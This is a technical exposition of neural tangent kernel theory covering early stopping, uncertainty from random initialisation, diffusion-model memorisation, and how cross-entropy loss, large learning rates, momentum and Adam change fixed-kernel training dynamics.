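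$$b_j^2\, e^{-2t\lambda_j/N} + s^2 \big( 1 - e^{-t\lambda_j/N} \big)^2.$$

The signal that the network has not yet learned makes up the first term, and the noise that it has already fitted makes up the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to stop for this direction alone:

$$t_j = \frac{N}{\lambda_j} \ln\!\Big( 1 + \frac{b_j^2}{s^2} \Big).$$

The same stopping time applies to all directions. In the two-point example, let the squared signal be $9s^2$ in the shared direction and $s^2/9$ in the difference direction. The total expected error is $9.1 s^2$ before training, $2s^2$ after complete training, and $1.2 s^2$ if training stops at about $t = 2.5$. If the two signals are swapped, the best stopping time lowers the error only from $2s^2$, its value after complete training, to $1.9s^2$, because the network fits nearly all the noise in the fast direction before it learns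 the signal in the slow one.

Early stopping therefore helps most when the signal lies mainly in directions with large eigenvalues. Jacot and colleagues use this to motivate early stopping, arguing that directions with small eigenvalues are typically noisier. Whether they are noisier depends on the task, and the dynamics don't guarantee it.

An explicit penalty has a similar effect. Kernel regression with penalty $c\|f\|_K^2$ multiplies the component $c_j$ by $\lambda_j/(\lambda_j + Nc)$, where gradient flow multiplies it by $1 - e^{-t\lambda_j/N}$. With $c = 1/t$, the two factors are 0.091 and 0.095 when $t\lambda_j/N = 0.1$, 0.50 and 0.63 when it is 1, and 0.91 and 1.00 when it is 10. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that the risk of gradient flow at time $t$ is at most 1.69 times the risk of the penalised solution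 with penalty $1/t$. The bound needs no assumptions on the features, though for prediction error it holds on average over possible signals. It applies to a linearised network that starts from zero output, because such a network is a least-squares model with the parameter gradients as its features.

### Estimating the stopping time from the training data

In practice the signal and noise levels are unknown, so people usually set aside some data and stop training when the error on it begins to rise. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference*, derive a stopping time from the training data alone.

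They start from a random-effects model, a standard statistical tool that splits observations into a structured random signal $u$ and independent noise $\varepsilon$:

$$y = f_0(X) + u + \varepsilon, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(u) = s^2 \big( e^{tG/N} - I \big), \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(\varepsilon) = s^2 I.$$

The best linear unbiased predictor of $u$ is $\operatorname{Cov}(u)$ times the inverse of the total covariance $s^2 e^{tG/N}$, applied to $y - f_0(X)$. This equals $(I - e^{-tG/N})(y - f_0(X))$, which is the change gradient flow has made to the training predictions by time $t$. The formula for $t_j$ helps explain the choice of covariance. If the expected squared signal in each direction is $e^{t\lambda_j/N} - 1$ times the noise variance, then $t$ is the best stopping time for every direction. In the two-point example at $t = 2$, the ratio of expected squared signal to noise variance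 is 3.35 for the shared direction and 0.70 for the difference.

Training time is now a parameter of a statistical model, so we can estimate it. Under the model, the expected value of $c_j^2$ is $s^2 e^{t\lambda_j/N}$, so the quantities $c_j^2 e^{-t\lambda_j/N}$ should all have the same expected value. Yao and colleagues use restricted maximum likelihood, which amounts to choosing the $t$ at which these quantities are uncorrelated with the eigenvalues. At earlier times, directions with large eigenvalues still have too much error left, and at later times they have too little. The criterion is convex in $t$, so it cannot have separate local minima.

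For the targets 1 and 0, both directions start with the same error, as they would on average if the targets were pure noise, so the rule gives a stopping time of zero. For the targets 1 and 0.5, the initial squared error in the shared direction is nine times that in the difference direction, and training stops at $t = 4.7$. Yao and colleagues also propose deciding whether to train with a significance test, which checks whether the initial errors are more concentrated in directions with large eigenvalues than they would be under noise.

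They prove that, for a fixed kernel, the expected prediction error at the estimated stopping time approaches the error at the best possible stopping time as the dataset grows. The noise need not be Gaussian, but the signal must lie almost entirely in directions whose eigenvalues are far above average, and a fixed share of the eigenvalues must be far below average. The basic theorem covers new targets at the training inputs, and it extends to new inputs under further conditions.

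Their experiments used finite networks, whose kernels can change during training. In three simulations with 1,000 training points and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the rule stopped after 104, 124 and 27 steps. The best stopping times were 3.7 to 8.9 times later, but the test error had nearly levelled off by then. The rule's test errors were 0.138, 0.146 and 0.821, compared with 0.139, 0.149 and 0.827 for stopping based on held-out data. Some of this small advantage may come from training on every example, since the rule needs no held-out data.

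Yao and colleagues then predicted four clinical traits from protein measurements in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. The rule stopped training after 33 to 140 steps, and its test errors were again slightly lower than those of the held-out method. These results suggest that the kernel at the start of training contains enough information to choose a stopping time for these networks. The theorem does not cover kernels that change during training or losses other than the squared loss.

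### Where training ends

Many functions fit the training data exactly, and the fixed-kernel flow selects the one closest to $f_0$ in the RKHS norm. To prove this, write $h = f_\infty - f_0 = \sum_i \alpha_i \Theta(\cdot, x_i)$ with $\alpha = G^{-1}(y - f_0(X))$. Any other interpolating function whose difference from $f_0$ lies in the RKHS has the form $f_0 + h + g$, where $g$ is zero at every training input. By the reproducing property, $\langle h, g \rangle_K = \sum_i \alpha_i\, g(x_i) = 0$. Hence

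$$\|h + g\|_K^2 = \|h\|_K^2 + \|g\|_K^2,$$

and any nonzero $g$ takes the function further from $f_0$.

Kernel regression on the shifted targets $y - f_0(X)$ has coefficients $(G + NcI)^{-1}(y - f_0(X))$, which approach $\alpha$ as the penalty $c$ goes to zero. Training therefore ends at $f_0$ plus the kernel regression solution with vanishing regularisation. For an infinitely wide network, one can compute this end point without training if the dataset is small enough to invert $G$.

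The distance the function travels depends on how well the targets match the kernel. In the two-point example, fitting the targets $(1, 1)$ requires a squared RKHS norm of 1.36, and fitting $(1, -1)$ requires 3.78.

### A random start

A wide network starts from a random function $f_0$, and training does not remove all of that randomness. In the infinite-width limit, $f_0$ is a Gaussian process with mean zero and the covariance kernel $\Sigma$ of the output layer. Define the row of weights

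$$A_t(x) = k(x)^\top G^{-1} \big( I - e^{-tG/N} \big), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad f_t(x) = f_0(x) + A_t(x) \big( y - f_0(X) \big).$$

The trained output is a linear combination of Gaussian values plus a constant, so it is Gaussian at every time $t$. Its mean is $A_t(x)\, y$, and its covariance between two inputs is

$$\begin{aligned}
\operatorname{Cov}\big(f_t(x), f_t(x')\big) = {} & \Sigma(x, x') - A_t(x)\, \Sigma(X, x') - \Sigma(x, X)\, A_t(x')^\top \\
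& + A_t(x)\, \Sigma(X, X)\, A_t(x')^\top .
\end{aligned}$$

As $t \to \infty$, the variance vanishes at the training inputs, where every network's output matches the target. At other inputs, networks with different random starts still give different outputs.

This resembles Bayesian inference, which also begins with a distribution over functions and narrows it around the data. If the prior is a Gaussian process with covariance $\Sigma$ and the observations are exact, the posterior has mean $B(x)\, y$ with $B(x) = \Sigma(x, X)\, \Sigma(X, X)^{-1}$, and covariance

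$$\Sigma(x, x') - B(x)\, \Sigma(X, x').$$

Training only the last layer gives exactly this distribution in the limit, because the tangent kernel is then $\Sigma$. This makes $A_\infty$ equal to $B$, so two of the four terms in the covariance cancel.

When all layers train, the weights $A_\infty$ come from the tangent kernel $\Theta$, but the initial randomness still comes from $\Sigma$. A prior with covariance $\Theta$ would give the same mean but a different variance, so Lee and colleagues, in their paper on wide networks as linear models, conclude that the trained outputs are not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model. They note a possible exception when $\Theta$ and $\Sigma$ are proportional, as in a network with no biases and an identity nonlinearity.

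The trained network's final variance at $x$ is the variance of $f_0(x) - A_\infty(x) f_0(X)$. Replacing $A_\infty(x)$ with $B(x)$ would give the smallest possible variance, which is that of the Bayesian posterior with prior $\Sigma$, so the variance of trained networks is at least as large as the posterior's. In the two-point example, at a new input 60 degrees beyond $x_2$ and 120 degrees from $x_1$, trained networks have mean $-0.32$ and variance 0.279, while the posterior has mean $-0.42$ and variance 0.260.

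Lee and colleagues tested the formulas on 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons, trained on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the outputs followed the predicted curves throughout training, while the Bayesian prediction was similar but noticeably different. This gap can be small. *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that the two methods' mean predictions on MNIST agreed extremely closely at infinite width.

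One way to recover a Bayesian interpretation would be to replace the initial function with a Gaussian process of covariance $\Theta$. The four terms would then simplify again, this time to the posterior covariance for a prior with covariance $\Theta$. *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* (2025) instead adds regularisation to the flow and shows that a linearised network then converges to the posterior mean for such a prior with noisy observations. That result covers the prediction of one network, not the spread across many.

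The spread is useful even without a Bayesian interpretation, because it is large where the data provide little information. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, use it to explain random network distillation, a measure of uncertainty that requires less computation. This method trains one network to imitate another that keeps its random starting weights, and treats a large remaining error as a sign of an unfamiliar input. At infinite width, the initial error is the difference of two independent draws with covariance $\Sigma$, so its covariance is $2\Sigma$. The flow then drives this error to zero on the training inputs, just as it removes the initial randomness in an ensemble. Half the expected squared error is therefore the variance across separately trained networks. Zanger and colleagues also design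 a different function to imitate, so that the error is distributed like a draw from a Bayesian posterior minus the posterior mean.

### Diffusion models that learn first and memorise later

For some models, reaching the end point of training would be a failure. A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it, using a network trained with squared loss to estimate the noise added to real images. If the network fits this objective perfectly over all possible noise, the model reproduces its training images. But diffusion models often produce new images for a long stretch of training before they begin to copy.

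Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, trace this delay to the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix. Suppose there are $M$ images with $d$ pixels each, and the network sees every image with $m$ different samples of noise, so that $N = Mm$. For a fixed kernel that depends on the inner product of its inputs, and $M$ much larger than $d$ but still proportional to it, they find two groups of $d$ eigenvalues that matter:

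- The generalisation group has eigenvalues of order $Mm/d$. Its eigenvectors follow the main directions of variation in the data.
- The memorisation group has eigenvalues of order $m$. Its eigenvectors follow the noise that distinguishes copies of the same image, and the group is absent if each image appears with only one noise sample.

Dividing by $N$ gives decay rates of order $1/d$ and $1/M$, so memorisation starts later by a factor of order $M/d$. More training images delay it further. Urfin and colleagues derive the eigenvalues with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous in general. They also calculate the error of the learned function for data with equal variance in all directions. After complete training, a systematic error remains regardless of the number of images, but with the best regularisation it shrinks as $M$ grows.

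Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, study a similar fixed-kernel problem with an exact average over the noise and $M$ proportional to $d$. They prove that training passes through three phases:

1. At times of order $d$, the model learns the covariance of the data, and its test error reaches a minimum.
2. At times that are larger powers of $d$, the training loss vanishes. The model has forgotten the covariance and fits the training images with narrow bumps around each one. A typical new input misses all the bumps, so the model is overfitted but does not yet copy.
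3. Only after a time longer than any power of $d$ does the model reproduce the training images. Its test error is then twice that of the second phase.

What Urfin and colleagues call memorisation is therefore only partial in this kind of limit, as they acknowledge.

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues also prove that, from the generalisation phase to the onset of overfitting, the generated samples follow a Gaussian distribution that depends only on the mean and covariance of the data, so a model of this type could not learn to draw a face. They suggest that feature learning, low-dimensional data or an architecture suited to images could overcome this limit.

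Experiments by Urfin and colleagues support the last two possibilities. They computed the fixed kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network on small greyscale photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset, and kept only the $r$ largest eigenvalues, which approximates early stopping. With 3,072 images, a small $r$ gave blurry faces, an intermediate $r$ gave new faces, and keeping all the eigenvalues reproduced the training images. The $r$ at which plausible faces appeared hardly depended on $M$, while the $r$ at which copying began grew in proportion to $M$. Contrary to the theory, the generalisation group contained about $M$ eigenvalues instead of $d$, probably because natural images vary much more in some directions than in others.

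They then trained a finite U-Net, a standard network for diffusion models, on 256 faces. Its kernel changed during training, so none of the theorems applied. The two groups of eigenvalues still remained separate while the share of copied images rose from 0 to 86%. When they added a penalty strong enough to suppress the memorisation group, the network copied no images in 10,000 steps, whereas about half its images were copies without the penalty. The penalty did not worsen the test loss.

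## What changes with cross-entropy loss, finite steps or other optimisers?

The exact solution for a fixed kernel assumes squared loss, infinitely small steps and plain gradient descent on the whole training set. In practice, most classifiers use cross-entropy loss, training takes finite steps, and large models usually use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using that parameter's past gradients.

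### Cross-entropy loss

Take two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$. The network's output $f$ is now a score, called a logit, which the logistic function turns into a probability $1/(1 + e^{-f})$ for the class $+1$. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class:

$$\ell = \ln\big(1 + e^{-y f}\big), \qquad c_i = -\frac{y_i}{1 + e^{y_i f(x_i)}}.$$

The function-space equation holds for any differentiable loss, so with a fixed kernel the logits follow

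$$\partial_t f(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Theta(x, x_i)\, \frac{y_i}{1 + e^{y_i f(x_i)}}.$$

With cross-entropy loss, training is still the gradient flow of a convex cost in the RKHS of the kernel. But the right-hand side of the flow equation is nonlinear in $f$, so the errors along different eigenvectors of the Gram matrix no longer decay independently. The equation has no general closed-form solution, so Lee and colleagues solve it numerically in their paper on wide networks as linear models.

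For a single training point with kernel value 1, label $+1$ and a starting logit of zero, the equation is $\dot f = 1/(1 + e^f)$, and its solution satisfies $f + e^f = t + 1$.

| Time | Logit | Training signal $\lvert c \rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.102 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.0103 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |

The cross-entropy loss reaches zero only at an infinite logit, so the logit never stops growing. The signal decays like $1/t$, and its integral over time, which here equals the logit, grows like $\ln t$. Under squared loss with target 1, the integral would never exceed 1.

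Jacot and colleagues' theorem on the constant kernel requires this integral to stay bounded as the width grows. The integral is at most $T$ over a fixed training time $T$, because $|c_i|$ is at most 1, but it has no bound over unlimited time.

For the network of many neurons and one training point, the relation $\Theta^2 = \Theta_0^2 + 4(f^2 - f_0^2)/n$ holds for every loss, since $c$ cancels when the rate of change of $\Theta$ is divided by that of $f$. Under cross-entropy $f$ grows forever, so at any finite width the kernel does too, though the change can take a long time to become noticeable. Starting from $\Theta_0 = 2$ and $f_0 = 0$, the kernel has risen by 10% when the logit $f$ reaches $0.458\sqrt{n}$. With 100 neurons this happens at about $t = 47$, and with 10,000 neurons at about $t = 4 \cdot 10^{19}$.

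Yu, Tian and Chen proved a general result of this kind in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*. For fully connected and residual ReLU networks of any finite width, the gap between the empirical and the limiting kernel reaches at least

$$\frac{\lambda_0}{2N^2}$$

at some time and some pair of inputs, where $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting Gram matrix. Widening the network does not lower this bound. The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its limit forever, the smallest eigenvalue of its Gram matrix would stay positive and training would drive every logit to infinity. The kernel values on the training inputs would then go to infinity as well, so the kernel could not have stayed close to a fixed limit.

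In one experiment, Yu and colleagues trained a network of width 2,000 on six evenly spaced points on a circle with alternating labels. All six logits and the kernel kept growing over 10,000 epochs. Kernel values also kept growing in a network of width 500 that learned to separate odd from even MNIST digits. Yu and colleagues note that the kernel appears to go to infinity in these runs, but they have not proved that it does.

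They conclude that tangent kernel theory is a poor tool for studying classification. That seems too strong, since the theorem assumes a fixed width and unlimited training time, while real training stops. When Lee and colleagues trained networks on two CIFAR-10 classes with cross-entropy, the wider ones stayed close to their linearised versions for longer.

### Keeping the logits finite

Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, give two ways to keep the kernel nearly constant at all times. One is to add a penalty that pulls the parameters towards their initial values:

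$$L(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \|\theta - \theta_0\|^2.$$

Gradient flow never raises this sum, which starts at $C(f_0)$. The penalty alone can therefore never exceed $C(f_0)$, and

$$\|\theta_t - \theta_0\| \le \sqrt{2\, C(f_0)/\gamma}.$$

This distance does not depend on training time and stays bounded as the width grows. Since the Hessian of a wide network is small throughout any ball of fixed radius, the network stays close to its linearised version. Plenk and colleagues prove that for smooth nonlinearities, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the gap is at most a constant times $(\log n)^p/\sqrt{n}$ at all times and on any bounded set of inputs, where $p$ depends on the architecture. The result covers ordinary hard labels but not standard weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero, moving them a distance that grows with the width.

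Setting the velocity of the linearised network to zero gives an equation for the trained predictor in the wide limit:

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) - \frac{1}{\gamma N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Theta(x, x_i)\, c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the derivative of the loss at the final prediction $f_\infty(x_i)$. One first solves the equation on the $N$ training inputs, after which it gives the prediction at any other input. For the single training point above, it reduces to $f(1 + e^f) = 1/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the logit ends at 3.36, a probability of 0.97. The solution is also the function that minimises $C(f) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\|f - f_0\|_K^2$, so training amounts to regularised kernel logistic regression with an offset.

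The other way is to use targets that give every class a positive probability, as in label smoothing. If the target probability is 0.9 instead of 1, the loss is lowest at a logit of $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$, so training has a finite end point without any penalty. Plenk and colleagues prove the same error rate for this case. When each class has its own score, adding the same number to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the theorem requires either fixing one class's score or comparing the scores after subtracting their mean.

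Both results depend on which function one linearises. Softmax, which generalises the logistic function to several classes, is nonlinear, and Liu and colleagues had shown that the kernel of a network with a nonlinear output moves even at infinite width. Plenk and colleagues therefore count softmax as part of the loss. They linearise only the scores that enter it, then apply softmax to the linearised scores to get the probabilities. In an experiment with three classes, the kernel of the scores stayed constant while the kernel of the probabilities changed.

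They also repeated the odd-or-even MNIST experiment. With hard labels the kernel kept growing, and with label smoothing it levelled off only after changing noticeably. With a penalty of strength 0.01 it hardly changed, even though the network was not very wide. Label smoothing kept the kernel less stable than the penalty did, which fits the theory, because the theorem requires a wider network when the loss is flat near its minimum.

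### How large can a step be?

With squared loss and a fixed kernel, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the list of residuals by a matrix:

$$r_{k+1} = \Big(I - \frac{\eta}{N} G\Big)\, r_k, \qquad r_k = \Big(I - \frac{\eta}{N} G\Big)^{k} r_0.$$

The power replaces the exponential $e^{-tG/N}$ everywhere in the solution for gradient flow. Along an eigenvector of $G/N$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each step multiplies the error by $1 - \eta\lambda$. The error shrinks if this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, so training converges from every start exactly when

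$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $G/N$ and all the eigenvalues are positive.

For the two training points 60 degrees apart, the eigenvalues of $G/N$ are 0.736 for the shared error and 0.264 for the difference, so the limit is 2.72.

| Learning rate | Factor for the shared error | Factor for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
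| 2 | −0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 | −0.84 | 0.34 |
| 3 | −1.21 | 0.21 |

At a learning rate of 2.5, the shared error changes sign at every step but still shrinks. At 3 it grows, although the difference shrinks faster than at 2.5. So the largest eigenvalue limits how fast training can correct errors along the other eigenvectors.

Lee and colleagues' theorem on finite steps requires a learning rate below a stricter threshold, $2/(\lambda_{\min} + \lambda_{\max})$, which is 2 in this example. No factor then exceeds $1 - \eta\lambda_{\min}$ in absolute value, and they use this bound to prove that the errors decay geometrically while the kernel stays nearly constant. Between this threshold and the true limit, the oscillating error along the top eigenvector becomes the slowest to shrink. The stricter threshold is at least half the true limit, and the two are nearly equal when the smallest eigenvalue is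 tiny, as it usually is on real data.

Cross-entropy allows larger steps because the second derivative of the logistic loss is at most $\frac{1}{4}$. With a fixed kernel, any learning rate below $8/\lambda_{\max}$ therefore lowers the cost at every step.

### When a step is too large for the initial kernel

With a truly fixed kernel, a learning rate above the limit makes the loss diverge. A finite network can escape because the growing error changes its kernel. Take the network of many neurons again, now with target zero. One step changes the output and the kernel to

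$$f' = f\Big(1 - \eta\Theta + \frac{\eta^2 f^2}{n}\Big), \qquad \Theta' = \Theta - \frac{\eta f^2}{n}\,(4 - \eta\Theta).$$

Suppose $n = 10{,}000$, $\Theta = 2$, $f = 1$ and $\eta = 1.5$, above the limit of 1. At first the output roughly doubles and changes sign at every step, while the kernel hardly moves. After seven steps the output has size 57, comparable to $\sqrt{n}$, and the kernel has fallen to 1.27. This is below $2/\eta = 1.33$, so the output begins to shrink. It then goes to zero while the kernel settles at 0.15.

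*The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) introduced this behaviour as the catapult mechanism. In the update for $\Theta$, a large output raises the kernel instead of lowering it when $\eta\Theta$ exceeds 4, so the highest usable learning rate for this model is $4/\lambda_{\max}$, with $\lambda_{\max}$ taken at the start of training. Meltzer and Liu (2023), in *Catapult Dynamics and Phase Transitions in Quadratic Nets*, proved that the catapult occurs in a large class of models, including networks with one hidden layer and a homogeneous nonlinearity. They showed that for a range of learning rates the norm of the weights falls whenever the loss becomes large. In the many-neuron network, the squared norm of the weights is exactly $n\Theta$, so the kernel falls with the norm.

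*Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) compares the change at $2/\lambda_{\max}$ to a phase transition, because it becomes sharper as the width grows. The output of a wider network must grow larger before its kernel changes, and in the infinite-width limit the kernel does not change within a fixed number of steps.

### The edge of stability

Training can also reach the limit from below. For squared loss, the Hessian of the loss is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_\theta f(x_i)\, \nabla_\theta f(x_i)^\top$ plus a term proportional to the residuals. The first part has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $G/N$, so the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, called the sharpness, is close to $\lambda_{\max}$ when the residuals or the network's second derivatives are small.

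In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness of networks trained on the full dataset often rises until it reaches $2/\eta$ and then hovers there. The loss oscillates but keeps falling over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability and, according to *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026), observed it across architectures, datasets and loss functions. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jiang, Cohen and Li, 2025) describes the same behaviour for the kernel's top eigenvalue under squared loss. The learning rate thus influences the kernel, which can't happen in the fixed-kernel theory.

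Damian and colleagues explained why the sharpness does not keep rising, and called the mechanism self-stabilisation. As *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) summarises it, once the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$ the parameters begin to jump back and forth along the top eigenvector. Higher-order terms turn this oscillation into a slow drift towards lower sharpness. In the many-neuron network with target $y$ and residual $r$, one step changes the kernel by

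$$-\frac{4\eta\, r y}{n} - \frac{\eta r^2}{n}\,(4 - \eta\Theta).$$

While the prediction rises from zero towards its target, $ry$ is negative and the first term raises the kernel. When $\eta\Theta$ is near 2, the residual changes sign at every step, so the first term largely cancels over two steps, but the second term lowers the kernel by about $2\eta r^2/n$ at each step.

Gradient flow cannot describe this behaviour, so researchers have looked for other equations. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) derives a differential equation for the time-averaged path of the optimiser, and this equation accurately predicts long training runs. The equation takes a lot of computation to solve, is less accurate at very large learning rates and may fail for networks with ReLU. *Edge Flow* (2026) also reproduces the oscillations in sharpness and the spikes in the loss.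 *The Origin of Edge of Stability* derives the value $2/\eta$ from a function of two consecutive parameter vectors, without following the dynamics step by step.

Not every training run reaches the edge of stability. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate allows it to rise. That level also depends on the optimiser.

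Jiang and colleagues studied what happens to the kernel's eigenvectors at the edge. They measured how well the Gram matrix matches the list of targets $y$ by

$$\frac{y^\top G\, y}{\|y\|^2\, \|G\|_F},$$

where $\|G\|_F$ is the root of the sum of squared entries. The ratio is high when the targets lie mostly along the leading eigenvectors, where training corrects errors fastest. In linear networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers trained to about the same loss, larger learning rates led to higher alignment. In a fully connected network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step while the sharpness was falling. While the sharpness was rising, the average change per step was between −0.0014 and 0.0003. For linear networks with one hidden layer, they also give a theoretical analysis in which the falling sharpness contributes to the alignment.

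### Mini-batches and momentum

Large datasets make it too slow to compute the full gradient at every step, so stochastic gradient descent uses a small random batch $B$ of examples. With a fixed kernel, each step changes the function by

$$f_{k+1}(x) = f_k(x) - \frac{\eta}{|B|} \sum_{i \in B} \Theta(x, x_i)\, c_i.$$

In the two-point example, a step on the first point alone with $\eta = 1$ fits that point's target exactly but raises the prediction at the second from 0 to 0.47. A step on the second point then corrects that error but lowers the prediction at the first to 0.78. If the steps keep alternating between the two points, the remaining error shrinks by a factor of 4.5 with every pass through the data.

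Yang and Littwin proved in 2021 that infinitely wide networks follow this equation for any architecture that a tensor program can express. They wrote out the proof for batches of one example and a fixed number of steps. Treating $W^\top$ as independent of the weight matrix $W$ works at initialisation but fails after the first step. The update to a lower layer contains $W^\top v$, where $v$ is the gradient with respect to the output of $W$, and the next forward pass multiplies this by $W$. The product $WW^\top v$ has a component along $v$, and the lower layer's update affects the network's output through that component.

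Momentum adds a multiple $\mu$ of the previous parameter change to each step. For the linearised network, the function then obeys

$$f_{k+1}(x) = f_k(x) + \mu\,\big(f_k(x) - f_{k-1}(x)\big) - \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Theta(x, x_i)\, c_i.$$

Lee and colleagues take the limit of small steps with time $t = k\sqrt{\eta}$ and obtain a second-order equation:

$$\ddot f(x) = -\frac{1 - \mu}{\sqrt{\eta}}\, \dot f(x) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Theta(x, x_i)\, c_i.$$

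With momentum and squared loss, the error along each eigenvector behaves like a damped spring, so predictions can overshoot their targets. Momentum also raises the step-size limit from $2/\lambda_{\max}$ to $2(1 + \mu)/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\mu$ is the momentum coefficient. In the two-point example with $\mu = 0.9$, the limit rises from 2.72 to 5.17.

Neither method changes the solution a linearised network reaches under squared loss, provided the network fits the data, because every update is still a combination of the gradients at the training inputs.

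### Adam and sign-based methods

Many optimisers multiply the loss gradient by a matrix $P$, called a preconditioner, before taking a step. In continuous time $\dot\theta = -P\,\nabla L$, and the chain rule gives

$$\partial_t f(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top P\, \nabla_\theta f(x_i)\big]\, c_i.$$

If $P$ is constant, symmetric and positive definite, the bracket is a kernel. The earlier theory then applies with this kernel in place of $\Theta$, but the RKHS norm and the interpolating function that training converges to are different.

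Adaptive methods compute $P$ from the gradients. Sign descent, the simplest example, moves every parameter at the same speed against the sign of its derivative. A linear model $f(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ that starts at $\theta = 0$ and trains on the input $(2, 1)$ with target 3 ends at $\theta = (1.2, 0.6)$ under gradient flow and at $(1, 1)$ under sign descent. Both solutions fit the training point, but at $(0, 1)$ they predict 0.6 and 1 respectively. Doubling the error would double the speed of gradient flow but would not change the speed of sign descent.

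If sign descent uses one example at a time, something like a kernel survives. The sign of a product is the product of the signs, so the output at $x$ changes by $-\eta\, \mathrm{sign}(c_i)$ times

$$\nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\big).$$

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, derived this formula to describe the early stage of training with Adam. At that stage, if the learning rate is small, Adam's moving averages are taken over nearly identical gradients, so dividing one average by the square root of the other leaves little more than the gradient's sign. The formula is not symmetric. In the linear model, it gives 3 for $x = (2,1)$ and $x_i = (1,3)$, but 4 if the inputs are swapped. It therefore has no RKHS, and Malladi and colleagues also use a symmetric version that takes the sign of both gradients.

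Even this formula fails for larger batches, because the sign of a sum is not generally the sum of the signs. Suppose the linear model's predictions are too low at both $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and the derivative of the loss with respect to each prediction is $-1$. Separate steps of size one move the parameters by $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, a total of $(0, 2)$. A joint step moves them by the sign of the summed inputs $(1, 2)$, which is $(1, 1)$.

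Yang and Littwin (2023), in *Tensor Programs IVb*, found what replaces the kernel in general. They consider any optimiser that updates each weight by a function $Q$ of that weight's own gradients, which includes Adam. In the infinite-width limit with a suitable scaling, a hidden layer's contribution to the change in $f(x)$ is $-\eta$ times

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\delta(x)\, h(x)\; Q\Big(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \delta(x_i)\, h(x_i)\Big)\Big].$$

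Here the random variable $h$ describes the layer's inputs, and $\delta$, which is independent of $h$, describes the backpropagated derivatives. If $Q$ leaves its argument unchanged, the expectation splits into the layer's usual kernel terms. Otherwise the expectation is a nonlinear function of the errors $c_i$. Training does not change the distributions of $h$ and $\delta$, so the rule that turns errors into changes in the function stays fixed. For Adam, the rule also takes the errors from all earlier steps as inputs. The theorem covers mini-batches and momentum, but it holds the number of steps fixed as the width grows and requires a smooth nonlinearity, which excludes ReLU.

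*Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) recovers a kernel by changing the optimiser. It replaces Adam's running average of squared gradients with its expected value. This makes the infinite-width limit computable while keeping momentum and adaptive step sizes.

This fixed-rule behaviour can also occur with adaptive optimisers. Yang and Littwin show that, as with stochastic gradient descent, how the initial weights and learning rates scale with width determines whether hidden features change in the infinite-width limit. But the same scaling rule can have different effects under different optimisers. With PyTorch's default settings and the largest stable learning rate, very wide networks stay in the kernel regime under stochastic gradient descent, but their features change under an idealised version of Adam.

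## How closely do real networks follow the fixed-kernel flow?

A real network has a finite width and trains for a finite number of steps, so it can follow the fixed-kernel equations only approximately. To test the approximation, one can measure how much the kernel changes, or compare the network's predictions with those of its linearised version as both train. One can also compare how well the two perform on new data. These measures can give different results. For example, with squared loss, if all the kernel's values grow by the same factor, training speeds up but leads to the same function. A network that follows its linearised version closely may also perform worse on new data than one that does not.

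### Early tests on small problems

In 2018, Jacot and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers to approximate the product of two coordinates. They computed the kernel between one point on the unit circle and all the others, before training and after 200 steps. The kernel's values grew during training, which they called inflation. The growth was clear at width 500, but at width 10,000 the kernel stayed almost fixed. A wide network trained on one point showed the same pattern.

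They also trained ten networks of width 50 and ten of width 1,000 on four points of the circle, for 1,000 steps each, to check where training ends. At both widths, the mean and spread of the trained functions were close to those of the predicted Gaussian distribution. This shows that a narrow network can end up near the predicted functions, although four points are an easy test.

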